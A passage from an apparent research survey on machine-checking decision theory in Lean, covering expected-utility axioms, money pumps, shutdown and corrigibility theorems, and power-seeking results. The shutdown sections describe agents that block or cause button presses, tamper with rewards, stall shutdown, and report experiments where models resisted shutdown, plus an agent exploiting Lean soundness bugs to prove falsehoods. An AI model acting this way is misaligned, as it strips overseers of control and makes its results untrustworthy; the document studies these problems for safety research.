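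Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean version and reports that formalization made the boundary conditions of the axioms more precise. However, the continuity axiom printed in the paper fails at exactly such a boundary. It requires only $p \succsim q \succsim r$ and $p \succ r$, and concludes that for some $\alpha$ and $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succ q \succ \beta p + (1-\beta) r .$$

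Let $p$ and $q$ both be a guaranteed trip to Paris, and let $r$ be the village. The axiom then implies that the agent strictly prefers some gamble between Paris and the village to Paris itself. Independence implies the opposite, as Li proves in the paper's first claim. No agent with any strict preference satisfies these axioms, so the existence theorem covers only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries. The paper's proof also uses the axiom in this form, so the problem isn't just one misprinted line.

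Requiring $p \succ q \succ r$ would repair the continuity axiom, and the proof would then treat the two ends of the scale as separate cases. Proving the converse, that expected utility maximizers satisfy the axioms, would have exposed the fault, because an ordinary expected utility maximizer doesn't satisfy the printed continuity axiom. Parsert and Kaliszyk did prove the converse. Li checks in Lean that expected utility maximizers satisfy independence, but the printed code doesn't check that they satisfy continuity.

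The paper's applications to AI alignment have similar problems. One condition, described as making an AI avoid catastrophic outcomes, requires that for every lottery with some chance of catastrophe there is a lottery the AI likes at least as much. This is always true, because the second lottery can be the same as the first. Another listing is presented as constructing a utility function, but it returns 0 for every outcome, with a comment that calls this a placeholder.

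### Wakker's theorem

Peter Wakker's additive representation theorem concerns options with several attributes, such as jobs with a salary and a commute. An agent whose preferences satisfy suitable axioms ranks the options by a sum $V_1(x_1) + \dots + V_n(x_n)$, with one term per attribute. If each attribute is what the agent receives in one possible state of the world, this sum can serve as expected utility.

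The hard part is building a numerical scale from comparisons alone. For example, we can start with some salary and find the higher salary that exactly compensates for a commute of 20 minutes instead of 10. We then repeat this from the new salary, using the same change in commute each time. These salaries form a standard sequence, whose steps are equal in value even if not in dollars. The proof must make the steps finer, calibrate the scales of different attributes against one another and join them into one sum.

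Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, formalized much of the surrounding theory, including a proof that a suitable ordering has a continuous numerical scale. Checking their work on uniqueness in Lean also exposed a mistake, an intermediate condition that required one fixed difference in value to equal every other difference. Their public version of Wakker's theorem contains no `sorry` and uses only the three standard axioms, but they openly state that it takes the construction of the sum as a hypothesis. Most of the theorem's difficulty is in that hypothesis, so the full theorem still lacks a Lean proof.

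Li and colleagues' main claim is that double cancellation does not follow from the basic axioms. In its two-attribute form, this condition requires that if $(a,y) \succsim (b,x)$ and $(b,z) \succsim (c,y)$, then $(a,z) \succsim (c,x)$. Any agent that ranks options by a sum satisfies it, since adding the two inequalities cancels $b$ and $y$. But the agent in their main counterexample ranks options by a sum, so it satisfies double cancellation, as one of their lemmas implies. The counterexample shows only that the axioms don't guarantee arbitrarily fine standard sequences. A separate three-attribute example supports the narrower claim that independence for each single attribute doesn't imply double cancellation. Li and colleagues also write that the missing hypothesis could come from the full standard-sequence construction, which they expect to take months. If so, double cancellation isn't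 independent of Wakker's axioms.

### Savage's theorem and Dutch books

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, while Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. Savage's theorem seems to have no machine-checked proof. Its probabilities need only be finitely additive, but Mathlib's measures are countably additive, so a Lean author who used the standard definition would change the theorem.

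A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together lose money in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the probability axioms: probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a tautology has probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible claims add up. If an agent's probabilities violate these axioms, a trader can offer it a Dutch book, much as traders profit from inconsistent prices in the market behind logical induction. Conversely, an agent that satisfies the axioms can't be Dutch booked, because every set of bets it considers fair has an expected value of zero by its own probabilities, so the bets can't lose in every case.

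The closest machine-checked result is by Doty (2026), in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, in Isabelle. Let A be "the NASDAQ rises 1% by Friday" and B the same claim about the S&P 500. A trader buys bets on A for \$0.40 and on B for \$0.50, and sells bets on "A and B" for \$0.30 and on "A or B" for \$0.70. The trader takes in \$1.00 and pays \$0.90, and the payouts cancel however the markets move. The profit is certain because every probability function satisfies

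$$P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B).$$

Doty proves that a list of bets guarantees a profit exactly when a corresponding inequality holds for all probability functions. The Dutch book theorem instead starts from an agent's probabilities and concerns whether any list of bets guarantees the agent a loss. A prover could probably establish its finite version quickly.

### A money pump as a decision tree

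Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and $10. It pays $1 each time to swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and ends with an apple and $7.

An agent that looks ahead escapes this pump. It knows it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second means ending with an apple and 7. It prefers a cherry and 9, so it stops after one trade. But a different sequence of offers catches this agent too:

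1. Pay 1 to keep the apple for good, or continue.
2. Take a banana at no charge, or continue.
3. Take a cherry or an apple at no charge.

At step 3 the agent would choose the cherry, so at step 2 it would compare a banana with a cherry and take the banana. At step 1 it compares an apple and 9 with a banana and 10, and pays 1 for the apple. It ends with an apple and 9, although it could have had an apple and 10. The agent strictly prefers one option in each comparison, so its preferences force every step.

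In Lean, the claim needs a tree, a rule for choosing and a definition of loss:

```lean
inductive DecisionTree (X : Type)
  | stop (x : X)
  | choose (left right : DecisionTree X)

def outcomes {X : Type} : DecisionTree X → List X
  | .stop x => [x]
  | .choose l r => outcomes l ++ outcomes r

def solve {X : Type} (better : X → X → Bool) : DecisionTree X → X
  | .stop x => x
  | .choose l r =>
      if better (solve better r) (solve better l) then solve better r
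      else solve better l

def Pumped {X : Type} (better dominates : X → X → Bool)
    (T : DecisionTree X) : Prop :=
  ∃ y ∈ outcomes T, dominates y (solve better T)
```

The function `solve` works backwards from the last choice, and goes right only if the agent strictly prefers the outcome it expects there. `Pumped` means the agent could have reached an outcome that dominates the one it got. `dominates` has to mean "the same fruit and more money". If it meant only "preferred", the agent that stopped with a cherry and 9 would also count as pumped, because it prefers a banana and 8. With cyclic preferences, for every outcome there can be another that the agent prefers.

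### When the agent ranks neither option above the other

Completeness is harder to defend with a money pump. *There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent might strictly prefer neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

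In the standard pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the agent first chooses whether to take the egg plus a dollar. If it declines, it chooses between the plain egg and the album. It may decline because it might then get the album, which isn't worse than the egg plus a dollar. It may then take the plain egg, which isn't worse than the album. It ends with an egg when it could have had an egg and a dollar. But its preferences didn't require this, because it could have taken the album. *Absolutist AI* (2023) likewise says one can show that agents with incomplete preferences *may* pursue dominated strategies, but not that they *must*.

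Even the weaker conclusion requires the extra assumption that the agent ignores the offer it declined when it breaks the tie at the second step. Thornley proposes a policy that drops this assumption, under which the agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After declining the egg and a dollar, the agent has to take the album. If strict preferences are transitive and the agent knows all the offers in advance and can predict its own choices, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. Suppose the policy ruled out option D because D was worse than A, which the agent had declined, and left only C, which the agent liked less than D. C would then also be worse than A, so the agent would have had no reason to decline A.

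Read literally, the policy doesn't cover a pump that starts by offering the plain egg and only then offers a choice between the album and the egg plus a dollar. An agent that expects to choose the album later may accept the plain egg at once, before it has turned anything down. A rule that considers the whole tree avoids this:

```lean
theorem safe_outcome {X : Type} (better : X → X → Prop)
    [IsStrictOrder X better] (T : DecisionTree X) :
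    ∃ x ∈ outcomes T, ∀ y ∈ outcomes T, ¬ better y x := by
  sorry
```

The theorem states that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it never prefers an outcome to that same outcome, then every finite tree has an outcome to which the agent strictly prefers no other. To find one, start at any outcome and keep moving to a preferred one, which must stop because there are finitely many outcomes and no cycles. An agent that heads for this outcome never passes up anything it strictly prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a formal choice rule by Petersen (2023) that also protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

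The agent does have to remember its plan. Suppose it always takes the album when offered a plain album or an egg plus a dollar, and always takes the egg when offered a plain egg or an album plus a dollar. Both habits are compatible with its preferences. If it first chooses which of these two offers to face, it ends up with a plain item either way, although the other offer included the same item plus a dollar. An agent with no memory therefore has to coordinate its arbitrary choices. It could do so by following a complete ranking, but it would then look like an agent with complete preferences.

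### Must capable agents be coherent?

The claim that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation seems to go back to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro. Thornley argues that Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity, and that none of the theorems people cite supports the claim.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Agents that satisfy certain axioms maximize expected utility | No mention of losses |
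| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | No mention of losses or preferences |
| Dutch book | Beliefs that violate the probability axioms allow a sure loss | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all positive | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

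Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a money pump for each of the four axioms and defends them as requirements of rationality. To defend completeness this way, it may be enough to show that incomplete preferences permit a loss. That isn't enough to support a prediction about AI systems, because a system with incomplete preferences could have a policy that prevents losses. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to such a system.

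Some critics replied that the title goes too far, since the cited theorems are real and do describe kinds of coherence. Others asked for a realistic example of a capable, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is pressure toward goal-directed behavior, which could be true even if no theorem forces every agent to be coherent. The strength of this pressure depends on the drawbacks of coherence and on training. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Bales (2023) for the view that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can have significant drawbacks and limited benefits. *Absolutist AI* points out that developers can also reward things other than the value of outcomes.

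Theorems settle part of this dispute. If an agent breaks ties without regard to offers it declined, a gap in its preferences like the one between the egg and the album can lead to a loss. If it plans over the whole tree, it never has to lose. These results are compatible because they assume different rules for choosing. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) similarly identifies three premises in each Dutch book argument, only one of which is a theorem. Thornley is right that the cited theorems don't show that capable agents must have complete preferences. Whether training tends to remove the gaps is an empirical question, and it matters for proposals that use incomplete preferences to keep an agent from resisting shutdown.

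### Claims worth stating in Lean

The best first target may be a version of `safe_outcome` with chance events. Each plan then leads to a lottery, and a finite tree has finitely many plans, so there is again a plan to which the agent prefers no other. If the agent later strictly preferred to deviate from this plan, by independence it would have preferred the altered plan from the start. Transitivity and independence are therefore enough for the agent to avoid both dominated plans and choices against its preferences, without completeness or continuity. The proof is short, and the theorem would show which axioms this kind of safety needs.

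Several published results would extend it. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) discusses agents that have a set of expected utilities instead of one. For example, such an agent could strictly prefer an option only when every utility function in the set ranks it higher. *Math appendix for "Why you must maximize expected utility"* proves results without continuity, which would cover an agent that cares about money only when its chances of survival are equal.

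*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) proves that a probability distribution either is a suitable average of an agent's later beliefs or admits a money pump, but not both. Suppose the agent will believe that rain has probability 0.6 whatever happens, but the distribution gives rain 0.5. The agent will accept a bet that pays 2 if it rains and loses 3 if it doesn't, because the bet's expected value is 0 under its later beliefs. Under the distribution, the expected value is $-0.5$. With finitely many states, proving the theorem should be a manageable exercise in linear inequalities.

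The example of the agent without memory also raises the question of which tie-breaking rules avoid dominated outcomes in every finite tree, if each choice can depend only on the tree still ahead. Following a complete ranking is sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose the only outcomes are the egg plus a dollar, the plain egg and the album. An agent can choose the album over the egg plus a dollar, choose the plain egg over the album, and still avoid a dominated outcome in larger trees by taking the plain egg only when the extra dollar is unavailable. A full answer would show how much coherence the threat of exploitation forces on such an agent.

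## Shutdown and corrigibility theorems

An agent that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to stay switched on, because it can achieve more of its goal that way. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) also requires that any successors the agent builds obey the button. It's easy to meet some of these conditions but hard to meet them all at once.

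### Utility indifference

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts, someone presses a shutdown button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. The utility function $U_N$ scores normal work, and $U_S$ scores shutting down. The simplest design uses $U_S$ after a press and $U_N$ otherwise.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from normal work and 2 from shutdown, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is $0.7\times10+0.3\times2=7.6$. If blocking the button reduces its utility by 1, it gets 9 by doing so, and therefore blocks the button. If shutdown gives a utility of 20 instead, the agent does best by causing the button to be pressed.

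Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent to the press. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, the agent receives $U_S+f(a_1)$ after a press, where $a_1$ is its first action and

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

The expected utility is then $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]$ whether or not the press happens, so the agent has no incentive to change the probability of a press. After a press, $f(a_1)$ is a constant, so the agent just maximizes $U_S$, which means shutting down.

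This design fails in two ways. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Making the machinery stop when the button is pressed takes some effort, and $f$ fully compensates the agent for whatever $U_S$ would deduct if the machinery kept running, so the agent won't make that effort, however small.

In the other failure, the agent arranges its own shutdown in case of bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, then "no press" implies heads, so its expected utility is 10. Soares and colleagues think a different treatment of hypothetical events might fix this, but they see the first failure as central to the method.

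### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took another approach and made the agent uncertain about what people want. In their off-switch game, an agent can carry out an action, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let an overseer decide.

Suppose the agent believes the action's value $u$ to the overseer is uniform between −40 and 60. Acting at once is worth the average, 10. A perfectly rational overseer who knows $u$ allows the action only when $u$ is positive, so deferring is worth

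$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]=\int_0^{60}\frac{u}{100}\,du=18.$$

The agent gains 8 by deferring because the overseer stops the harmful actions. A wrong decision by the overseer blocks good actions and allows bad ones, so its expected value is $\mathbb{E}[\min(u,0)]=-8$. If the overseer decides wrongly with probability $e$, whatever the value of $u$, deferring is worth $18(1-e)-8e=18-26e$.

| Overseer's error rate | Value of deferring | Gain over acting at once |
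|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 7.6 | −2.4 |

The agent stops deferring when the error rate passes $8/26$, or about 31%. It tolerates fewer errors as it becomes more confident. If it believes $u$ is uniform between −10 and 30, acting is still worth 10, but deferring to a perfect overseer adds only 1.25 and the error limit falls to 10%. An agent that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring.

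The agent may also know something the overseer doesn't. If it knows that $u=30$ and expects a less informed overseer to stop the action, it does better by acting. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that such private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several agents and finds deference in particular cases.

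Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the programmers have misdescribed what the agent should be uncertain about. An agent built to maximize people's internal satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would study the question but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Thornley's First Theorem in words

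Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents than expected utility maximizers. In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, which makes one less likely, or try to cause a press, which makes one more likely. The theorem states that if an agent meets six conditions and prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the reverse preference, it will reliably try to cause the press.

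| Part of the statement | In words | Is its meaning disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The agent's choice changes only the probability of a press | Yes: the model has no request from a person |
| "Prefers" | The agent ranks lotteries and never picks an action it ranks strictly below another | Yes: a trained system may have no such stable ranking |
| Option Set Independence | The ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | Yes: utility indifference violates it |
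| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account now | Little: a useful agent has to think a step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Histories that differ only in what the agent tried to do to the button are equally good | Yes: this excludes agents that care about obeying |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good lotteries changes nothing | Little |
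| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in a circle | Little |
| Better Chances | A higher probability of the better lottery is better | Little |

Thornley's full proof is fairly long, but its main idea is simple. Because the agent doesn't care what it tried to do to the button, its three actions amount to three mixtures of the same two lotteries, and it picks the mixture with the most of the better one. For an expected utility maximizer, this is a single inequality. Let `u` be the value without a press, `p` the value after one, and `f` and `g` the probabilities of a press if the agent prevents it or leaves the button alone:

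```lean
example (u p f g : ℝ) (hup : p < u) (hfg : f < g) :
    g * p + (1 - g) * u < f * p + (1 - f) * u := by
  nlinarith [mul_pos (sub_pos.mpr hup) (sub_pos.mpr hfg)]
```

The theorem's implications for real systems are less clear. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to shut down may change what an agent prefers, either because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful or because the agent cares about respecting requests. An agent that cares about respecting requests violates the indifference to button manipulation.

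Thornley answers that training a strong and general enough aversion to manipulating the button would be hard, since the concept is complicated and developers can't verify what a system has learned. Thorstad replies that an agent would need this specific aversion only if it were otherwise willing to ignore urgent requests. A proof in Lean would not help settle this disagreement, and tests on older models support both sides. In an experiment Thorstad describes, three of thirteen models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time when it would interrupt their task. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

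### Discrimination and patience

The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will usually care whether someone presses the button. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short run or a long one and, between runs of the same length, prefers the one with more facts. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long one. For example, if it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one.

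The Third Theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent would give up one fact today to gain three more tomorrow, and prefers working on both days to being shut down tomorrow. By transitivity, it prefers giving up the fact and avoiding shutdown to keeping the fact and being shut down. Thornley concludes that patient agents will sometimes make sacrifices to manipulate the button. But the agent also gains three facts in the option it prefers, so this preference alone doesn't show that it would give up a fact merely to block the button.

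### Agents with no preference about length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes giving up completeness, the condition that rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. For example, it prefers a run that yields five facts to one that yields four if both last a day, but has no preference between a one-day run and a two-day run.

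Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths. *Towards shutdownable agents* describes a related property, neutrality, under which the agent never gives up utility to shift probability between lengths. Suppose an agent finds 4 facts in a short run and 10 in a long one, each with probability 50%. Blocking the shutdown button takes time, so the agent would find only 3 or 9 facts, but the probability of the long run would rise to 90%. Blocking raises the expected total from 7 to 8.4, so an ordinary agent blocks the button. A neutral agent compares the totals at each length, 4 with 3 and 10 with 9, and leaves the button alone because blocking lowers both.

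Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to choose randomly between run lengths and collect as many coins as possible in whichever length they got. The agents learned to do both almost optimally. Thorstad objects that an agent that ignores length can miss many coins. If a short run yields one coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score doesn't measure this loss because it compares the agent only with the best result for each length. The loss may be acceptable if people rather than the agent should decide how long it runs.

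Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, reject the condition that an agent must not cause its own shutdown. They propose an AI whose goal is to shut down, so that if it escapes human control, it switches itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues warned that such an agent might do harm to make people press the shutdown button, a problem Goldstein and Robinson consider less serious.

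### Rewarding deference directly

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves an impossibility result and a positive one. The impossibility result shows that an agent maximizing a single reward tampers with that reward when switching off gives zero reward and an available action replaces all future rewards with a larger constant.

In the positive result, the agent has five goals: waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. In a one-round off-switch game, waiting scores +1 on the first goal, while acting without approval or switching itself off scores −1. Suppose the goals have weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, in that order, the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the impact penalty is 0 or 1. Compared with either alternative, waiting gains 14 on the first goal and loses at most 13 on the others (8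 on truth, 3 on impact and 2 on the task). The agent therefore waits, whatever it or the overseer knows.

The proof is easy because the reward for waiting is large enough to outweigh everything else. The design adds the five goals into a single number, so it avoids the impossibility result by changing what earns a reward. Shutdown on request is built into the rules of the game, because an overseer's refusal takes effect automatically once the agent waits.

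Writing the definitions in Lean would reveal a more specific problem. Nayebi counts the switch as functional in a state if waiting, followed by an order to stop, leads to a shutdown state. But the set of shutdown states includes, by definition, every state that results from waiting and an order to stop:

```lean
inductive Move | act | wait | off
inductive Reply | goAhead | stop | silent

variable {State : Type} (f : State → Move → Reply → State)

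def shutdownStates : Set State :=
  {t | (∃ s, t = f s .off .silent) ∨ (∃ s, t = f s .wait .stop)}

def ButtonFunctional (s : State) : Prop :=
  f s .wait .stop ∈ shutdownStates f

theorem always_functional (s : State) : ButtonFunctional f s :=
  Or.inr ⟨s, rfl⟩
```

The switch therefore counts as functional even in a state where someone has cut its wires, and the second goal never penalizes anything. The one-round theorem still holds because its proof doesn't use that goal.

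In Nayebi's version for many rounds, the weights alone can satisfy the assumptions only if the agent values each round at less than half of the one before, which makes it very impatient. A patient agent can avoid shutdown in order to keep collecting the reward for deferring. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the last, and the overseer will shut the agent down if it waits now, but one unapproved action would permanently change the overseer's mind. The first goal gives no reward after a shutdown, so the agent gets a total reward of 1 if it waits and $-1+0.9+0.81+\dots=8$ if it acts.

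This example also suggests a repair, which is to continue the reward for waiting after an ordered shutdown. Always waiting would then earn the maximum possible reward on the first goal, and a large enough top weight would make the agent wait at any discount factor below 1.

Nayebi also gives a bound meant to guarantee that the agent benefits people over many rounds. It requires the lowest expected task utility during safe behavior to be at least the maximum possible task utility. The two must therefore be equal, and the bound allows no error. Even perfect deference doesn't guarantee a benefit. In one of Nayebi's examples, a careless overseer who approves everything approves an action worth −2 when shutting down is worth −1.

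### Checking whether an agent is safe

No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by constructing, for any program P, an agent that takes one forbidden action if P halts and otherwise does nothing. A program that could decide this in every case would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, point out that this doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out a violation. For example, if an agent can act only while an approval flag is on, and only the overseer's approval can turn the flag on, induction covers every possible run. But any computable search for violations that always stops eventually will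 miss them in infinitely many unsafe programs, no matter how good the AI guiding the search is.

A proof of safety still relies on a sound checker, consistent axioms, a definition that captures what people mean by safety, and a model that matches the deployed system. Even the checker can be unsound. Kang and Kim report that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness problems that AI testing had found, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two proofs of a false statement.

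Nayebi also claims that a fast randomized algorithm can decide whether an agent has zero probability of misbehaving within a limited number of steps. As stated, this would imply a fast randomized algorithm for satisfiability, but nobody knows of one. An agent could toss coins and misbehave only if the results satisfy a given logical formula, so it would be safe exactly when the formula has no solution. Random tests can support the weaker claim that an agent rarely misbehaves. For example, an agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests.

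### What a prover could start on

None of these shutdown theorems seems to have a machine-checked version. The closest Lean work is the library by Duclaux and colleagues for programs that read each other's code, which does not model a shutdown button or an overseer.

| Result or question | Status | What a Lean version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference and its failures | Paper theorems | Finite sums and conditional expectations |
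| Off-switch game with a rational overseer | Paper theorem | Expected values |
| Thornley's three theorems | Paper theorems | Preferences over lotteries and trajectories |
| POST implies ignoring the probabilities of lengths | Paper theorem | The same, plus the further conditions |
| No program can identify every unsafe agent | Paper theorem | The halting problem |
| Is each of the First Theorem's six conditions necessary? | Exact open problem | For each condition, a proof without it or a counterexample |
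| Can a fast randomized algorithm detect any chance of misbehavior within a fixed number of steps? | Exact open problem | Complexity classes for randomized algorithms |
| Can one utility function meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions? | Definition-dependent | A limit on what the agent should pay to keep its successors obedient |
| Does an agent resist shutdown? | Definition-dependent | A choice between definitions of resistance |

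The question about the six conditions is probably easy, and answering it would show which conditions a designer could usefully violate. The question about randomized algorithms is at least as hard as a famous open problem in complexity theory.

Papers define resistance to shutdown differently. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting if it eventually shuts down, even if it first delays or improperly influences the decision. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, are stricter: the agent must obey and also ensure that the order comes whenever continuing would do more harm than good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that blocking the shutdown always be a worse option for the agent once a person wants it off. An agent that stalls for an hour after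 every press of the shutdown button could meet the first definition and fail the other two. A useful first Lean file would therefore include this agent as a test case, along with one that cuts the button's wires and one that asks a successor to carry on.

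## Power-seeking theorems

Power-seeking theorems are about how many possible goals favor staying switched on, gathering resources or keeping options open, whereas the shutdown theorems concern agents with particular kinds of preferences. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued informally that these behaviors help with most goals, a claim called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this claim for a standard model of decision-making.

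### Goals, policies and power

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has finitely many states and actions. At each step, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number and represents the agent's goal. A policy $\pi$ picks an action in every state, and its value from state $s$ is

$$V^\pi_R(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2R(s_2)+\dots\right],\qquad s_0=s,$$

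where the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, from every state.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over some distribution of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

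Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total to an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state with no exit has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose among $k$ final states, its power approaches $k/(k+1)$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the highest of $k$ such numbers has that average.

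This definition assumes the agent can find the best policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but few people would say they have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues also define a version based on the policies an agent would actually find. If there are five final states and the agent knows how to reach only three, its power is 3/4 instead of 5/6.

### Counting goals

Suppose an agent chooses once between left and right. Left leads to a final state $a$, where it stays forever. Right leads to a junction, where it chooses among final states $b$, $c$ and $d$. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters.

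There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the final states. Left is best only when $a$ has the 4, which leaves six ways to assign the other rewards, so right is best in the remaining 18.

A symmetry argument gives the same count without working out the best action for each assignment. If an assignment favors left, swapping the rewards of $a$ and $b$ moves the highest reward to $b$, so the new assignment favors right. Swapping $a$ with $c$ or $d$ does the same. Each of the six assignments that favor left thus produces three that favor right, and all 18 are different.

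Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is optimal for at least as many members as the alternative is. Their main theorem for average reward compares the long-run patterns of states that the agent can reach after each action. If the patterns available after one action include a relabeled copy of those available after another, and neither set shares states with the agent's remaining options, the first action is optimal for most reward functions. An off switch usually appears in an MDP as a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions when other permanent states are available. A second theorem covers every discount rate, but it requires whole paths to match, including their timing. The example fails that condition because going right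 takes one step longer to reach a final state.

Seeking power is not always optimal. Suppose an agent can go straight to a junction that leads to two final states, or first enter a hall, where it may also stay forever. With random rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, the hall has a power of about 3/4 and the junction about 2/3. But entering the hall is a detour unless the hall has a higher reward than both final states, which happens with probability 1/3. Turner and colleagues use a similar example to show that it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power.

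### Agents that don't optimize

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument doesn't need optimal agents. It needs agents whose choices change when their goals change. Let a decision procedure take a parameter, such as a reward function, and choose between a small set of outcomes and a large one. The procedure is $n$-fold retargetable if $n$ rearrangements each turn every parameter that favors the small set into one that favors the large set, and no two rearrangements ever produce the same parameter. In every orbit, at least $n$ times as many parameters then favor the large set. The counting step is short in Lean:

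```lean
theorem n_to_one {Θ : Type} (n : ℕ) (few many : Finset Θ)
    (φ : Fin n → Equiv.Perm Θ)
    (lands : ∀ i, ∀ θ ∈ few, φ i θ ∈ many)
    (distinct : ∀ i j, i ≠ j → ∀ θ ∈ few, ∀ η ∈ few, φ i θ ≠ φ j η) :
    n * few.card ≤ many.card := by
  sorry
```

`few` holds the members of one orbit that favor the small set, `many` holds the members that favor the large set, and `φ` lists the rearrangements. In the example, $n$ is 3, `few` has 6 members, and `many` has 18.

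The theorem covers agents that choose at random, agents that only tend towards better outcomes, agents that settle for "good enough", and even agents that minimize their reward. For example, suppose a "good enough" agent picks at random among the final states with a reward of at least 3. If $a$ has a reward of 1 or 2, the agent always goes right. If $a$ has 3 or 4, there is one acceptable state on each side, so the agent is equally likely to go either way. Twelve assignments therefore favor right, twelve favor neither, and none favors left. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that goes left whatever its reward function.

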